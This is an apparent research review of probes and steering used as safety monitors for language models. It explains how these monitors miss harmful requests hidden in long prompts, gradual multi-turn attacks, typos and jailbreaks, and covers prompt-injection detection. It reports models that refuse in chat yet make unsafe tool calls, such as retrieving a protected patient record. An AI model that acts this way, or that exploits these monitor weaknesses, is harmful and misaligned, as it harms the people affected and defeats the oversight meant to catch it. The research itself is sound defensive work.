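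The five models refused 44 to 76 per cent of the harmful chat requests. In the ordinary tool version, they made an unsafe call for 10 to 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it could not "quietly pull" a patient's protected record but retrieved it in the same turn.

Gupta and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts. In four of the five models, all except Llama-3.1-70B, activations had smaller projections onto it in the tool versions than in the chat versions. Within the tool prompts, a low projection still predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

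The cosine similarity between the chat direction and one computed from tool prompts was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command-R-7B and 0.21 in Llama. Yet Llama had the highest AUROC, so cosine similarity was again a poor guide to transfer.

To test how much the weaker signal explains, Gupta and colleagues took each tool prompt and restored the activation's position along the direction to its value on the matching chat prompt:

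| Model | Unsafe calls that stopped | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% |

Both columns are shares of all unsafe calls. In most models, the weaker signal explains only a minority of these calls, and restoring it mainly stopped the model from calling any tool. At least 80 per cent of the remaining calls were unsafe. Gemma's high figure comes from only about 40 prompts. Llama's results are also uncertain, because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29 per cent in one part of the study and 61 per cent in another. The tool versions were worded differently from the chat versions, so the presence of tools may not explain the whole gap.

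### Strengths from 7 to 18,500

Gupta and colleagues also added the refusal direction at a range of strengths, based on the gap between the average activations for harmful and benign chat prompts. This gap was 7 in Mistral and about 18,500 in Gemma, probably mostly because the models' activations differ in typical size.

Bajwa and Poesio measure steering strength in units of the gap, which removes the differences in scale between models, but the same strength still affects each model differently. At a strength of one gap, Qwen refused 33 per cent of benign chat requests and Llama 24 per cent, while Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. Half of Command-R's replies were incoherent.

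With tools available, the useful range was narrow. The table gives rates before and after steering, at strengths where nearly all replies were coherent:

| Model | Strength | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 27% → 17% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9 | 52% → 36% | 93% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20 | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |
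| Command-R-7B | 49 | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 450 | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12,162 | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |

In Mistral, steering at a strength of 5 reduced unsafe calls without affecting benign tool use, while a strength of 11 stopped nearly all tool use. In Command-R, benign tool use stayed at 49, but refusals of benign requests rose from 3 to 18 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues found no steering strength in any model that removed nearly all unsafe calls while leaving benign tool use and coherence largely intact. Recalibration would not solve this, because the direction mostly controls whether the model calls a tool at all, not whether the call is safe.

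## Misuse probes in Gemini, trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Developers can also use probes to decide which requests a model should answer. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on the results when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

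Training a model to refuse does not stop all misuse, so companies also monitor what users ask. Having a second language model read every request can double the cost of answering it. A probe costs over 10,000 times less because it uses activations Gemini has already computed. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because many harmless requests resemble them, such as a student's question about how a famous breach worked.

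### Fitting on some kinds of prompt and testing on others

Kramár and colleagues fitted the probes on one set of prompts, chose thresholds on a second (validation) and measured errors on a third (test):

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
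| Multi-turn attacks and harmless multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks and long ordinary requests | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks, which disguise an attack to get past safeguards | No | No | Yes |

The paper describes every test set as a shift from the training and validation data. Even among short, ordinary requests, the training set came from one Google product and the validation and test sets from another. The validation requests excluded coding, while the test requests were all about coding. Because of these differences, nobody could tune a threshold on the kind of prompt later used to test it.

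The researchers left long prompts out of training because of the cost. To make long test prompts, they added code from related public repositories to short requests. The ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

Attacks are rare among real requests, so even a low false-alarm rate would affect many innocent users. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

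### How averaging hides a short passage in a long prompt

Suppose a probe gives each token of a 50-token harmful passage a score of +4 and every other token −1. In a 200-token prompt, the mean score is (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 = 0.25, so a threshold of 0 catches the passage. In a 20,000-token prompt, the mean is (50 × 4 − 19,950) / 20,000, or about −0.99, so the same threshold misses it, even though the highest token score is still +4.

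The direction is as good as before, and only the pooling rule fails. Lowering the threshold would help little, because a long harmless prompt would average −1 and ordinary variation between prompts would hide a difference of 0.01.

Attention pooling, which learns to give some tokens more weight, has the same problem, but at longer prompt lengths. If each harmful token has 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the weighted mean is 3.35 in the short prompt but −0.76 in the long one, because the long prompt has so many harmless tokens.

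Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but tends to give longer harmless prompts higher scores. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 4, independently of the others, a harmless 200-token prompt has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing such a token. The chance rises to 18 per cent for a 20,000-token prompt and almost 100 per cent for a 900,000-token prompt.

A compromise is to average over short windows of tokens and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, one stray score of 4 and nine scores of −1 average −0.5, while a window inside the harmful passage still averages 4.

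### Results on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared several pooling rules. The moving-average rule uses a linear probe trained with mean pooling. When the probe is in use, the rule takes the highest value of a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token. MultiMax passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the maximum over tokens for each of several learned scores and adds these maxima together. The rolling-window probe also uses a small network, and takes the highest attention-weighted average across all windows of ten tokens.

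The first three columns give the percentage of attacks missed, and the last two give the percentage of harmless prompts flagged:

| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Long ordinary requests | Harmless multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
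| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

Comparing the two linear probes comes closest to testing the pooling rule alone, because both were fitted with the same method. Changing the pooling rule reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent, so a direction learned from short prompts could still detect harmful passages among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The comparison is imperfect because each probe had its own threshold and random starting point.

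The moving average also raised more false alarms. In the invented example, a single stray score of 4 lifts it from −1 to 1.5, because the newest token has half the weight. The longer windows are less sensitive to stray high scores, which may be why the rolling-window probe flagged only 1.2 per cent of long ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments.

An automated search over about 2,500 designs also arrived at max pooling. This is weaker evidence that max pooling transfers from short prompts to long ones, because the search used some long prompts as feedback.

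Including long prompts in the training data also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3 per cent of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Its overall weighted error was 2.38 per cent, compared with 2.64 per cent for the rolling-window probe, which was trained only on short prompts.

### Attacks that develop over several turns

Better pooling helped less with multi-turn attacks, which start out harmless and gradually become harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 26 per cent of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The moving-average probe missed 5 per cent but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The percentages for the harmless conversations are consistent with a set of just 61, so a gap of a few points between two probes is only a few conversations.

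Taking the probe's maximum score over short windows works well when a single passage reveals the attack. In a gradual attack, each turn may look acceptable on its own, so the probe can detect the attack only if later activations carry information from earlier turns. The probe could learn the relevant signs from examples of such conversations, but the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

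Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their evidence is stronger for the architecture, because the main comparison mostly keeps the training data the same. The long-prompt experiment supports the need for varied data, since adding the right kind of training data fixed an attention probe that otherwise missed 88 per cent of long attacks.

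### Pooling rules and typing errors

Other changes to a prompt can favour a different pooling rule. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested the same families of probe on typing errors, using Llama-3.1-8B and a mix of malicious and harmless prompts. A typo changes the activation sharply at the mistyped token, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens.

A linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 97.4 per cent of malicious prompts at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. Adding about three small errors per message, mostly near the end, reduced this to 85.4 per cent. A small network that averaged over the whole message lost only 0.3 points with the same errors. But when every second word contained a typo, that network lost 16.8 points, while the last-token probe lost 6.9. Attention and maximum pooling lost about 3.8 points.

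When errors came near the end of the user's message, the last-token probe lost 12 points. David and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.6 points by adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there, a few tokens past the errors. Training on messages with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A *cascade* combines a cheap detector with an expensive one. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has two thresholds. It classes prompts that score below the lower one as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and passes the rest to a language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, and fewer than 10 per cent of the prompts went to Flash. But the uncertainty intervals are wide, and attackers who adapt to the defence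 remain an unsolved problem.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. A probe runs while the model writes, and if its score passes a single threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system averages the two scores. The probe's scores correlated less with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, which is why combining their scores helps.

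A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if it passes the prompt to the language model. Suppose it passes on prompts with scores between −0.5 and 1. With mean pooling, the 20,000-token attack scores −0.99, so the probe classes it as harmless and the language model never receives it. The language model also has to classify long prompts correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55 per cent of the long attacks.

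### Prompt-injection probes across languages and models

A probe that reads a single activation doesn't need pooling. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* uses such probes to detect whether the latest tool result contains a hostile instruction. The probes read the activation just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, when the model has processed the whole context.

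The researchers built 92 settings from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Each setting combines a group of tasks, a system prompt and a style of attack. They trained on eight settings and tested on 16 in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the test settings.

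To test transfer between languages, the researchers made a Chinese copy of the benchmark with the same structure and trained probes on Qwen3-8B:

| Training language | AUROC on English | AUROC on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Changing the language therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.04. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on transcripts written by other models, about as well as those models' own probes did. Deception probes have worked less well on text from other writers, but whether a text contains a hidden instruction depends on the text itself, not on what any model intended.

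The threshold also seems to have transferred. The researchers used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning into the model's reasoning, with a threshold of 0.5 for every model. On new banking and travel tasks, this reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6 per cent to zero. The model still completed 89.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.4 per cent when every turn contained the warning and 92.4 per cent with no defence.

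Most of these tests used one benchmark, although a probe also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on examples from two others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found larger losses with a more mixed collection of 18 datasets, including jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as prompt injections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

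A likely reason is that 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89 per cent of the time. This shortcut is less useful in AgentDojo, where positive and negative examples come from the same tasks and system prompts. But Fomin also found large drops on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. Seven standard methods for improving transfer did not close the gap.

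Results on a single dataset could also depend heavily on the model. Probes trained without InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks on agents, detected 98.9 per cent of the attacks in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Qwen-3.5-2B. Because the dataset contains no harmless prompts, this result alone does not show whether the direction or the threshold failed.

### Probes built on similarity to reference examples

Another approach changes the input to the probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference examples, called *anchors*. For each text and each anchor, they join the activations from all layers into one vector, then compute the angle between the text's vector and each anchor's.

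An ordinary linear probe then uses the list of angles instead of the activations. If the anchors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), an activation of (1, 1) would become (45°, 45°), and so would (3, 3), because angles ignore length. Bakker and Louizos designed the method to move probes between models, much as Kim and Han moved refusal directions. They also tested whether it helps when the model stays the same and the data change:

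| Change of data | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH to GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| Between BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two sets of safety prompts | 0.783 | 0.779 |

In the mathematics test, the probe predicts whether the model's solution will be correct. Anchored probes also did better than ordinary ones in every transfer between trivia datasets, by up to 0.131. Some of the gain may come from the extra layers, since the ordinary probe used only one layer.

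The method made almost no difference for the safety prompts. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the anchors may not have covered the new data well enough. The real conversations in Toxic-chat lay further from their nearest anchors than the curated prompts in BeaverTails did. A developer could measure this distance without labels before using a probe on new data, but nobody has yet shown that it reliably predicts failure.

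### Choosing tests from expected use

Google would have had little reason to prefer the rolling-window probe if it had tested only on short prompts. That probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, compared with 10.0 per cent for the attention probe. On standard datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, where training and test examples came from the same source, the attention probe did slightly better, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979. Kramár and colleagues knew that users send Gemini very long prompts, and they found that the attention probe missed 88 per cent of the attacks in such prompts only when they tested it on them.

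A developer who tests a probe on every expected kind of prompt also needs a separate result for each kind, because a single average can hide a failure on one of them. In an earlier version of their analysis, Kramár and colleagues weighted missed attacks one fifth as heavily as they did later. With that weighting, the attention probe's overall error was 0.94 per cent, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though the probe missed 92 per cent of long attacks.

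These tests can be easy to build when the expected change to a prompt doesn't affect its label. A request for help with an attack is still harmful when surrounded by code, so the long prompts needed no new labels. Most typing errors don't change the label either, and they deserve their own test, since over 40 per cent of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical mistakes, according to an estimate cited by David and colleagues.

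The long attacks in this test may differ from real ones. Each contains a compact harmful request inserted into unrelated code, the case that window pooling handles best. A real attacker might spread the request over many files, and a probe that misses 3 per cent of the constructed attacks could miss a much larger share of those.
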